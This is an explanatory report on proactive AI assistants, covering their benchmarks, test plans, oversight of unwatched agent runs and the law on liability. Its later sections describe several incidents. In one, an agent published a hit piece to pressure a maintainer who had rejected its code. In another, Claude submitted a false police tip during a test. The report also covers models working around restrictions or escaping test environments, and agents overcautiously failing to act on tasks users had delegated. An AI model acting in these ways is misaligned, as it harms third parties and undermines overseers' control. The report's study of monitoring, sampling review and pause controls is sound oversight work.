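Precision is the share of the assistant's interventions that she needed, which is 4 out of 8, or 50%. Recall is the share of times she needed help that the assistant intervened, which is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of times she needed no help that the assistant intervened, which is 4 out of 15, or about 27%.

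Researchers don't all define the false-alarm rate this way. Lu and colleagues divided unwanted offers by all offers, which would give 50% here. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

None of these measures covers the quality of the help. An assistant that spotted the clash but moved the wrong appointment would score the same as one that moved the right one, so a test needs a separate score for what the agent did.

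### Finding a problem in a pile of documents

*Beyond Reactivity* (October 2025) presents PROBE, a benchmark that breaks unprompted help into three steps: searching for a problem, identifying it and resolving it. Each of its 1,000 cases describes an invented office worker, based on a real LinkedIn profile, and includes about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents. These contain one hidden problem, such as missing client paperwork, and the evidence is often spread over several documents. The agent has to pick out the relevant documents, describe the problem, choose the one action, out of about 25, that solves it, and fill in details such as the recipient of a reminder.

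GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best score on the last step, at 40%. GPT-5 was clearly better at finding the documents, and Claude was slightly better at describing the problem. Three people with mathematics or computer science degrees averaged 67% on the last step, even after the researchers had removed the irrelevant documents and summarized the rest. This suggests that some of the "right" actions may be debatable, so the 40% score may be a little better than it looks.

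Agents that searched the documents with tools, instead of receiving them all at once, scored at most 11%. These agents ran on GPT-5-mini, which did about as well as GPT-5 when both models received all the documents. The low scores matter for real assistants because few mailboxes fit into a single model call.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 40% figure does not cover newer ones. Every case in PROBE also contains a problem, so an agent that always assumes something is wrong is not penalized, and testing newer models won't change that.

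### Judging the moment

*ProAgentBench* tests whether a model can judge when to offer help, based on the previous five minutes of a person's computer activity. It uses more than 500 hours of work that volunteers, mostly students, allowed the researchers to record. It treats help as needed when the person turned to an AI tool.

The best model without special training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time on a test where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o-mini detected 96.2% of the real needs. But judging by the models' scores, it also offered help at about 86% of the moments when none was needed, compared with about 52% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers deliberately chose such moments to resemble real needs, so both models would probably do better in ordinary use.

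These models are also old, but the training results are still useful. Training on 741 real examples raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1%. The main weakness is the definition of a need, which leaves out anything the person never noticed, such as Marta's clash.

For *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios of four to six events each, about 50 invented people. The software replays a scenario's events up to some point and stops. The agent can then search the person's files and apps before it takes one action or none. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, with one verdict per response.

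Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.8%. Of the rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or went too far. Responses came too early almost three times as often as they came too late.

Much of the difference between two of Google's models comes from how often they did nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30% of its responses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did nothing in only 4%. At the 623 moments that both models faced, Pro gained about 6 percentage points of acceptable responses by intervening more often, but lost about 21 points at moments when doing nothing was right.

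An agent could find the right information and still fail to follow it. In one scenario, the stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 read the restriction but still added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Qwen3.8-27B sent only the two words, which the annotator accepted.

Reminders were acceptable 59.0% of the time when the agent had read relevant records first and 40.8% when it hadn't. Part of that gap comes from differences between models and moments, but Pei and colleagues still found a gap of about 9 points after adjusting for them, which is a good reason to let an agent read relevant records before it speaks. The software resets after every response, so HALO can't measure the effect of repeated interruptions. ProEvent, another 2026 benchmark, tests the timing of responses and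 updates to a timetable during ongoing chats, according to the same paper.

### Simulated users who react

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the user in 143 scenarios on a simulated phone, because a recording can't respond to an assistant. The user has to move through the apps screen by screen, while the assistant can read them all directly. For example, someone has a half-finished shopping list when a roommate texts that they are out of soap. The assistant should offer to add soap, but it can't change anything until the user accepts.

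Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each completed about 42% of the scenarios, the best result among seven models. Claude was inconsistent, solving 60.8% of the scenarios at least once in four attempts but only 18.2% in all four.

GPT-5 made more than twice as many offers to help as Claude, a difference that acceptance rates don't measure. The simulated user accepted 78.2% of Claude's offers and 70.2% of GPT-5's, but in every 100 turns, about 8 of GPT-5's offers failed, compared with about 3 of Claude's. A team should count failed offers per day as well as the share that users accept.

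Nathani and colleagues also added irrelevant notifications, up to six a minute. Claude's success rate held steady, while those of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 fell noticeably. Oh and colleagues report that KnowU-Bench tests similar behavior in agents that operate a phone's screen, including how they handle consent and what they do after a refusal.

Two other benchmarks measure initiative within work the user has requested. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can add a useful next step after the user signals that the task is done. *π-Bench* (2026) has 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, such as a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each professional works with the agent through 20 sessions, many of them linked. A session usually opens with a vague request, and the simulated user holds back several requirements. The proactivity score is the share of these requirements that the agent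 meets unprompted or asks about before the user has to supply them. A separate completeness score covers the finished work.

GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness score, 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% on completeness but only 43.1% on proactivity, because it often did good work only after the user had specified everything. Removing the earlier linked sessions lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5, so memory seems to save the user effort more than it improves the final product. However, the proactivity formula doesn't penalize pointless questions, so an agent could raise its score by asking about everything.

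### Weeks in a changing world

*VibeLifeBench* (2026) comes closest to simulating the work of an always-on assistant. Its 200 tasks, such as managing a renovation or a rental dispute, last a median of 29 simulated days. About a fifth of the 7,453 scripted events change something without notifying the agent. During a family trip to Japan, for instance, the agent has to notice that the mother's passport expires too soon, get a doctor's letter for the father's insulin, keep to a budget and ignore a phishing email about a visa fee.

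Fixed rules check the agent's output, including bookings, files, emails and replies, so no model has to judge the work. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 32.5 out of 100, and the other six models scored between 21 and 30. All seven models got worse as the weeks went on. Claude Opus 5's pass rate on the stage-by-stage checks fell from 52.0% in the first third of the timeline to 37.7% in the last third.

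The low scores partly reflect strict record-keeping rules. Many of the heavily weighted checks require a lasting record, so an agent that gave the user the right warning only in a chat message could fail them. The benchmark also doesn't let the agent choose when to run. Silent changes don't start a run, so the benchmark tests whether an agent looks for them once something else has started it.

### Proactivity-Gym

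Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to score an agent's skill, scheduling and choice of intervention depth separately. Its ten scenarios each last 7 to 10 simulated days and contain 124 tasks between them. In one scenario, a user named Jordan asks about the price of a £150 monitor. A good agent works out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday. Jordan has only 20 minutes that day, so the agent deals with the order and leaves the warranty until Sunday. On Friday, photos show that the wrong cable has arrived. On Sunday, the monitor's price drops to £135, and Jordan can claim £15 back, but only if the agent's earlier work led to a purchase.

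Every scenario has three versions of the simulated user. The "Reviewer" wants to approve changes, the "Planner" lets the agent prepare work, and the "Operator" delegates certain actions completely. Fixed rules determine whether the user approves a request, and a language model only phrases the reply, so the agent can't persuade the user to grant permission.

The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex). Each combination had 90 runs, three for every version of every scenario. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the harnesses each model ran in.

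| Model | Task capability (out of 100) | Scheduling | Matched the user's preferred depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% |

Task capability, which covers finding the need and doing the work well, rises steeply from the smallest model to the largest, but the depth score hardly changes. Across individual runs, capability correlated weakly with both scheduling (0.31) and depth (0.34). A more capable model therefore won't necessarily wait or ask at the right times.

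On average, every model except Claude Opus 5 scored below 20% on scheduling, but scores varied widely between harnesses. Claude Opus 5 scored 41.1% in Claude Code and 62.2% in OpenClaw, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 25.6% in OpenClaw. These runs had extended reasoning switched off, and turning it on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scheduling score in Codex from 10.0% to 17.2%.

The scoring rule understates how well the agents scheduled tasks. At one point in each scenario, two tasks compete, and the agent gets credit only if it turns to the urgent one and explicitly postpones the other. An agent that did the urgent task first without explicitly postponing the other would score zero. Across all combinations, agents picked the urgent task 44.3% of the time but postponed the other only 10.8% of the time. The benchmark has only ten of these decisions, so the percentages could change a good deal with ten different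 ones.

The depth errors often came from too much caution. When the user had delegated an action, the agents failed to make a valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 failed in 46%. In HALO, by contrast, most rejected responses were premature or excessive, but 69% of all responses were reminders or other ways of getting the user's attention, and only 16% carried out an action. Current agents are probably too quick to seek the user's attention, yet often fail to act once they have permission.

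### How the benchmarks compare

The best results below measure different things, so they don't rank the benchmarks by difficulty.

| Benchmark | User | Credit for doing nothing | Effects on later days | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE (*Beyond Reactivity*) | None | No | No | 40% on choosing the right action |
| *ProAgentBench* | Recordings of real people | Yes | No | 64.4% of moments right; 74.0% after training |
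| HALO (Pei and colleagues) | Invented, with human judges | Yes | No | 72.9% acceptable |
| PARE-Bench (Nathani and colleagues) | Language model | Only through fewer failed offers | No | 42.1% of scenarios |
| *π-Bench* | Language model | No | Across linked sessions | 67.0% proactivity; 67.6% completeness |
| *VibeLifeBench* | Scripted | Yes | Over weeks | 32.5 out of 100 |
| Proactivity-Gym (Oh and colleagues) | Fixed rules and a language model | Yes | Over 7 to 10 days | 65.1 capability; 51.7% scheduling; 52.4% depth |

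Several of these benchmarks include a simulated user, and there is direct evidence that language models imitate people's timing badly. *ProAgentBench* gave a language model the same possible moments for turning to an AI tool that real people had, and let it choose among them. People's requests came in bursts with long gaps between them, while the model spread its requests much more evenly. On a scale where 1 is extremely bursty, people scored 0.79 and the model 0.17. An assistant tuned on a simulated user like this could learn to offer help at the wrong intervals.

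Simulated users also don't get tired or annoyed the way people do. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their simulated user doesn't reflect how much people differ in trust. But the ranking of assistants stayed the same when they used other models as the user, so the benchmark is probably more reliable for comparing assistants than for predicting how many offers Marta would accept.

Model judges can overlook an agent's poor choice of depth when they rate trust. In Proactivity-Gym, two language models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated how far a user would trust the agent. Their ratings correlated strongly with the agent's capability (0.70) but only weakly with its choice of depth (0.23). They gave Claude Opus 5 more than 4.5 out of 5 for both understandability and technical competence, although it chose the wrong depth in almost half of its tasks. In the same researchers'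 study of people, participants lost a great deal of trust after a single overstep.

The two judges also gave different absolute scores. Gemini's average score for task completion was almost twice Qwen's, and Gemini marked agents as having picked the urgent task in 57% of runs, compared with 31% for Qwen. But their capability rankings of the model and harness combinations were almost identical. A team can use a model judge to choose between two versions of an assistant, but shouldn't use one to decide whether either is good enough for Marta.

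None of these benchmarks tested GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, two of the models OpenAI uses for dots, so current products may do considerably better. Long trials with real users would be more informative, but there are few. The field studies of Gumbo and of the coding assistant in Fleet each lasted only five days.

### A test plan in three stages

A team can start with cheap tests that can't hurt anyone, and involve real users only once the assistant has passed them.

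**Replaying past events.** The team copies a few weeks of email and calendar events from perhaps 20 people who have consented. It replays these events, stopping at many moments to record what the assistant would do, and uses copies of the apps so that no real messages are sent. As in HALO, the team should reset everything after each response, because the recorded events no longer fit once the assistant has changed something. The people whose events were copied should label the moments, since they know what they needed and how things turned out.

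Bui and Evangelopoulos recommend drawing test moments from both quiet periods and likely alerts, and keeping only limited or redacted data from real use. Quiet moments matter most, and the team needs many of them. If an assistant gets through 300 quiet moments without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence), or about two false alarms a day on the 200 daily events Marta's assistant sees. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 quiet moments without a false alarm, or roughly 15 days of her events. The team should also run an assistant that never does anything through the same replay. If the new assistant doesn't beat it once interruptions are counted against it, there is no reason to continue.

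A team can test the assistant in **suggest-only mode** for about a month. The assistant works on live events but can only make suggestions, and the team should enforce this limit through its permissions rather than its instructions. The team records each action the assistant would have taken and compares it with what the user then did. It also counts unwanted suggestions per day and the minutes users spend reading and correcting them.

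To find needs the assistant missed, the team can each week show each user a few randomly chosen moments when the assistant stayed silent, and ask whether a message would have been welcome. The team should set the passing standard before the test month begins, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The standard could be, for example, fewer than one unwanted suggestion a day and no proposed action that would have caused serious harm.

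The team should run a randomized trial in which half the users get the assistant with unprompted help and half get the same assistant working only on requests and schedules. They should randomize by user, because one day's interruptions affect how people treat the next day's messages. Randomizing by message is a good way to test timing. The trial should last at least two or three months.

The main outcome should matter to users and be measurable in both groups, such as missed appointments or late bill payments. Suppose 30% of people normally miss at least one appointment in a month, and the team hopes to reduce this to 20%. The team would need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Time spent on the assistant is a sensible second outcome, since an assistant could prevent a missed appointment each month and still take up more time than it saves.

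People who switch the assistant off must stay in the analysis with their original group. Those who find it annoying are the most likely to switch it off, so excluding them would make the results look far too good. If the company replaces the model during the trial, it should replace it for both groups on the same day. A new model should also go through the replay first, because a more capable model may still offer more unwanted help.

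## Overseeing runs that nobody is watching

Marta's assistant could pass every stage of that test and still make a mistake at three in the morning, when nobody is watching. When she types a request, she knows what she asked for, is probably at the screen when the work begins, and the work ends when she gets her answer.

An unprompted run may have no stated purpose, no one present and no natural stopping point. The missing prompt explains only some of the problems that can follow. If a problem would still occur after a user typed the same task at 11 p.m. and went to bed, it has another cause, usually high autonomy or a long task.

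Without a user prompt, how much of a run's purpose is stated depends on the trigger. For a scheduled summary, the instruction still describes the task. When a failed software test triggers the run, the agent applies a general instruction to a new case. For a periodic check, the record may contain only "look for anything that needs doing", which almost any action would fit.

Long runs go unwatched mostly because they are long. Nobody would be watching at three in the morning even if Marta had typed the task herself. But she would remember in the morning that she had asked for it, whereas after an unprompted run she may not know there is anything to check.

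An agent can lack a stopping point in two ways. A single run can go on too long, which a time limit solves. A trigger can also stay in force after the run ends, and because no one has to prompt the agent, it can repeat the same mistake every night. This matters little when the agent has low autonomy. For example, an assistant that can only write notes to Marta would leave her with thirty bad notes after a month.

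### How much review a company would need

Suppose Marta's employer gives each of its 500 staff an agent that runs every half hour. Each agent runs 48 times a day, for a company total of 24,000 runs. If 2% of those runs require approval and each request takes two minutes to review, reviewers need 16 hours a day for the 480 requests.

The requests also arrive at night, at about 20 an hour. A central team would need four or five full-time people to cover all 168 hours in a week. A team working only nine to five would start each morning with 320 requests, or almost 11 hours of reading.

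The 2% is an assumption, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a rough check, estimating that 0.8% of tool calls through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each of the company's runs made three tool calls, that rate would mean 576 irreversible actions a day, slightly more than the 480 requests. Nearly half of the calls in the study came from software engineering, so an office with more email and fewer programmers might well have a higher rate.

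Reviewers have much less to do if each request goes to the agent's own user, who would get about one a day. The user also knows better than a stranger whether the action is wanted. A central team still needs to review requests that involve customers, large payments or other employees' data, because the user may not see the risk or may benefit from approving them.

Approvals reveal nothing about runs in which the agent should have asked and didn't. To find those, somebody has to read the records of finished runs, and a random sample is the fairest way to choose them. If a fault occurs in a share f of runs, the chance that a sample of n runs contains no example of it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, that expression has to be no more than 0.05, so

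n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

| How often the fault occurs | Faulty runs a day | Runs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 20 | 1,200 | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1 run in 200 | 120 | 598 | 20 hours |
| 1 run in 2,000 | 12 | 5,990 | 200 hours |

These figures assume that the reader recognizes the fault every time. A reader who misses it half the time would need to read 1,197 runs instead of 598 for a fault that occurs once in 200 runs. The company could spread the 598 runs over a week, reading about 85 a day in under three hours, but 840 faulty runs would occur during that week.

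Periodic checks usually find nothing to do, so reviewers can look for most harmful faults in less time by sampling only the runs in which the agent acted. Suppose 90% of the runs end in a no-op and the 120 faults all occur among the other 2,400. The fault rate in that group is 1 in 20, so a reviewer needs to read only 59 runs, which takes two hours. Someone should still read a few no-ops each week, since the needs that an agent overlooked can only be in those.

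Random sampling rarely catches a fault that happens only once. If one of the day's 24,000 runs does something terrible, a random sample of 598 has about a 2.5% chance of including it. The company therefore has to prevent such an action or detect it automatically.

### How people supervise agents when they are present

Anthropic's study is the most detailed account of how people supervise agents in ordinary use, though most of it concerns people who are present while the agent works. It covers interactive sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, along with 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and programmers built on Anthropic's models.

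People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

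That seems plausible, but the figures don't show that the experienced users supervised well. The study acknowledges that they may have given the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so new users can look careful just because they have never opened the settings.

In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In an unwatched run, nobody would be there to help the agent or stop it. The agent also stopped by itself, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Over a third of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. With no user present, the agent has to wait for an answer or guess.

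Some of the tool calls in the broader data came from the kinds of agent discussed here. The study used Claude to rate groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. System checks during heartbeats scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Monitoring email for urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. So agents were already doing this work with little direction, and most of it was fairly harmless by Claude's estimate.

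About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, but Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people seem to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check. The ratings also apply to single tool calls, so a run that reads a private file and then posts a comment might look harmless at each step.

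Anthropic recommends against laws that require people to approve every action, and wants the focus to be on whether they can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells agents and has an obvious interest in light rules. Its recommendation still makes sense here, because approving all 72,000 of the employer's daily tool calls would take 200 hours even at ten seconds each. Intervening is the harder part of the recommendation to put into practice, since a person at a desk can interrupt by typing, but an employer whose agents run at night has to build another way to do it. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions was again limited to interactive use, so it doesn't show how well people supervise work they don't see.

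### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers had responded by requiring that a person who understands the changes be involved in any new code.

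In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement. Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the proposal as a matter of routine. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage a maintainer's reputation and shame them into accepting the code.

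The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account of the operator's explanation, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the agent worked on scheduled jobs with little supervision. So the run that produced the post probably began when a timer fired and the agent found that Shambaugh had closed its proposal. The operator had set it up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, a purpose that covers writing code but not what to do after a rejection.

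The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why. The operator's account is anonymous and hard to check, and the operator has a reason to play down any part in the post. If the account is accurate, the operator could have prevented the incident just by requiring a person to approve anything the agent published about a named individual.

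### A false tip to the police

A second case from 2026 shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed when nobody reads the records, although the run in this case was prompted. On 18 July at 11:27 p.m., during an automated test started by Anthropic, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

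The model reached a web page with a form for witnesses to a killing. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty. The test instructions were never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), but they did not rule out submitting forms.

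Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that the company had been reviewing stored test transcripts since July. It began with cybersecurity tests and left those it considered less risky, including this one, for last. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, after 81 days, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The department, which had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

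Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this case and the others it describes had minimal real-world impact. That is true of the tip, but Anthropic deserves little credit, because the spam marking and the police department's own review rules kept the tip from detectives. In related tests, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them by mistake because it expected another confirmation page.

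Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, but it explains the tip differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's view that Claude was apparently "only producing example content" and not trying to mislead anyone. This may be right, but the police would have received the same words whatever Claude intended. The company has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. It also says that its new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them. This is encouraging, though new cases will be harder to block than known ones.

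### A procedure for unwatched runs

Oversight has to begin before a trigger first fires. Every trigger should have a named owner who is a current employee and can change it or switch it off. If Marta runs customer support and sets up an agent that starts when a refund request arrives, she owns that trigger. When she moves to another department, the company should transfer it to her successor or turn it off on her last day in the job.

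The company also needs an inventory of its triggers, because it can't supervise an agent it doesn't know about. For each trigger, the inventory should list the owner, the purpose in a sentence, the people or programs that can start it, the tools the agent can use and the date of the next review. With four triggers for each of the 500 staff, the inventory would have 2,000 entries. Nobody would keep these up to date by hand for long, so the harness should create an entry whenever someone creates a trigger and block any trigger that has no owner.

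Each run should then leave a log that connects the trigger, the authority and the action. Here is an invented example from Marta's refund agent.

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Customer's email, received at 2:14 a.m. |
| Owner | Marta, head of customer support |
| Authority | Refund policy of 3 March: up to $50 without approval |
| Information used | The email, the order and the delivery record |
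| Action | Refunded $38 at 2:16 a.m. |
| Approval | Not required |
| Result | Payment service confirmed the refund |

A reviewer who sees only a list of actions would find a $38 refund and have to guess the reason. A log that also records the triggering email and the relevant policy lets the reviewer check whether the email justified the refund under that policy. The log partly replaces the missing prompt, because it gives the reviewer a purpose to judge the run against. The harness should write the log from what its tools actually did, since a model's own summary may omit a mistake or describe a failed action as a success.

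Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would never have found it. That is a good reason to keep logs for a long time. Long retention also means keeping customers' private messages, so the company could delete the text of emails after a month or two and keep the shorter record of trigger, authority and action for a year.

The harness, not the model, should enforce approval before irreversible actions. An instruction such as "Don't submit anything destructive" leaves the model to decide what counts as destructive. A tool that submits forms only to addresses on an approved list would have stopped the tip regardless of how the model interpreted that word. If nobody answers an approval request, it should expire and the action should not go ahead, because an agent could otherwise learn to treat silence as approval.

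Afterwards, reviewers should read every run that had serious consequences, a random sample of the other runs that took action, and a few that took none. Anthropic reviewed its riskiest tests first, which was reasonable because it had too much to read. But this left the supposedly safe tests unread for more than two months. Reading a small random sample from every group would have given at least some chance of an earlier warning, and would also have tested whether the groups were correctly ranked by risk.

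Automatic alerts have to cover the transcripts that people don't have time to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that followed incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Reading 481 million transcripts at two minutes each would take people 16 million hours. Software can search that many, but searching transcripts afterward finds only damage that has already happened.

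An alert is more useful if it also stops the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which detects when models try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It then blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An ordinary company could do the same for a payment to a new account or a message to an unusually large number of people, but it would have to choose the rules carefully. If one tool call in a thousand set off a false alert, Marta's employer would get 72 false alerts a day, and the people receiving them would soon stop reading them properly.

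Someone also needs to be able to pause the agents, and a pause is more complicated than it sounds. The employer's agents start about 17 runs a minute. If a run lasts five minutes, about 83 are under way at any moment. A pause that only turns off the schedules would let those 83 finish, and would leave events, retries and approved actions waiting in a queue to start later. A proper pause does four things:

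- It blocks new runs from every kind of trigger.
- It stops current runs before their next tool call and records how far each one got.
- It holds queued runs and messages that the agents have prepared but not sent.
- It suspends the agents' passwords and access keys, in case the harness itself is at fault.

Ending the pause also needs care, because after two hours about 2,000 runs would have built up, many of them out of date. The company should discard missed periodic checks, since the next one will look at the same things, and have the owners decide which events still need attention. It should also practice the whole procedure before an emergency, so that it can find and fix problems such as a pause button that covers only half the agents.

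Finally, the owner should regularly have to justify keeping each trigger. The three-monthly renewal that suits Marta's standing instructions at home would work here too, if the harness also showed how often the trigger fired and whether anyone used the results. If the owner ignores a further warning, the trigger should stop. At one minute per trigger, this takes each employee four minutes a quarter. The review is meant for triggers that do a little harm, or just waste money, because everyone has forgotten them. It would not have helped with the much rarer case of the MJ Rathbun agent, which ran for six days after its attack because its operator left it on.

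### What the law requires

How the main laws apply depends on who used the system, what it decided and whom it affected, not on whether somebody typed a prompt.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

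High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to essential services. Marta's calendar assistant is not high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants as their applications arrive normally would be, even if it does nothing else. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so sampled review, alerts and a working pause control could make up much of compliance.

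The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should plan for those later dates but check them against the Act's current consolidated text.

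Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

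If the hiring agent rejects an applicant at 2:20 a.m. and sends the letter, Article 22 of the GDPR very likely covers that decision. Having an employee click "approve" on 200 rejections each morning would not change this, because regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and information to reach a different result. Two minutes of review may be enough for a $38 refund, but it is short for a job application. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, so Marta's use of an assistant for her family calendar is probably exempt, but the company that provides the assistant is not.

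US law on automated contracts predates language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without an individual's review. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is likewise not invalid just because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

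If Marta's assistant accepts an internet offer at midnight, she therefore can't escape the contract just by proving that she was asleep. The dispute would be about attribution. The provider would argue that she chose the assistant, connected her payment card and told it to save money. She would argue that she had forbidden it to sign contracts, but the provider couldn't have known that. The 1999 law also lets an individual undo certain errors they make when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the errors. It is much less clear that this would help someone whose own agent made the error. The drafters mostly had simple ordering programs in mind, but in their comments they anticipated that later agents might learn and act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the law.

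Official guidance on agents is more recent but mostly not binding. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's access before they use it, divide responsibility clearly and require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias. In the same month, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator took the view that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. Spain similarly advises against permanent authorizations.

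### Who should answer for an unprompted act

These rules leave much room for argument about whether the user, the organisation that deploys the agent or the company that developed it should pay when the agent does harm that nobody asked for.

The user usually decides that the agent should run, and benefits when it works. Holding users responsible also gives them a reason to set sensible limits and review old instructions. This argument is strongest for someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who installed the software, chose the models and schedules, and did very little to supervise the result. It is weak for a subscriber who accepted a product's default settings. Marta can decide whether to connect her email, but she can't inspect the model or know that last night's update made it more willing to sign things.

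An organisation that deploys agents has much more control. It decides which events start runs, what the agents may do and how many people review them, and it can buy insurance. It is also the easiest party for an injured person to identify. In a 2024 case over wrong advice about a bereavement fare, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The chatbot was answering the customer's question, not acting unprompted, but it is hard to see why a company should be less responsible for a message it arranged to send without being asked.

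Developers can fix a fault for every customer at once, and they may be the only ones who can see that the same failure is happening in many places. If the model ignores a clear restriction, the deploying company may have done everything reasonable. Courts have begun to consider claims against suppliers. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday to go ahead, on the theory that its screening software had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated.

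The EU's revised Product Liability Directive clarifies developers' liability for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defect without proving negligence. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but would not cover the price of an unwanted internet contract or the harm to Shambaugh's reputation. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

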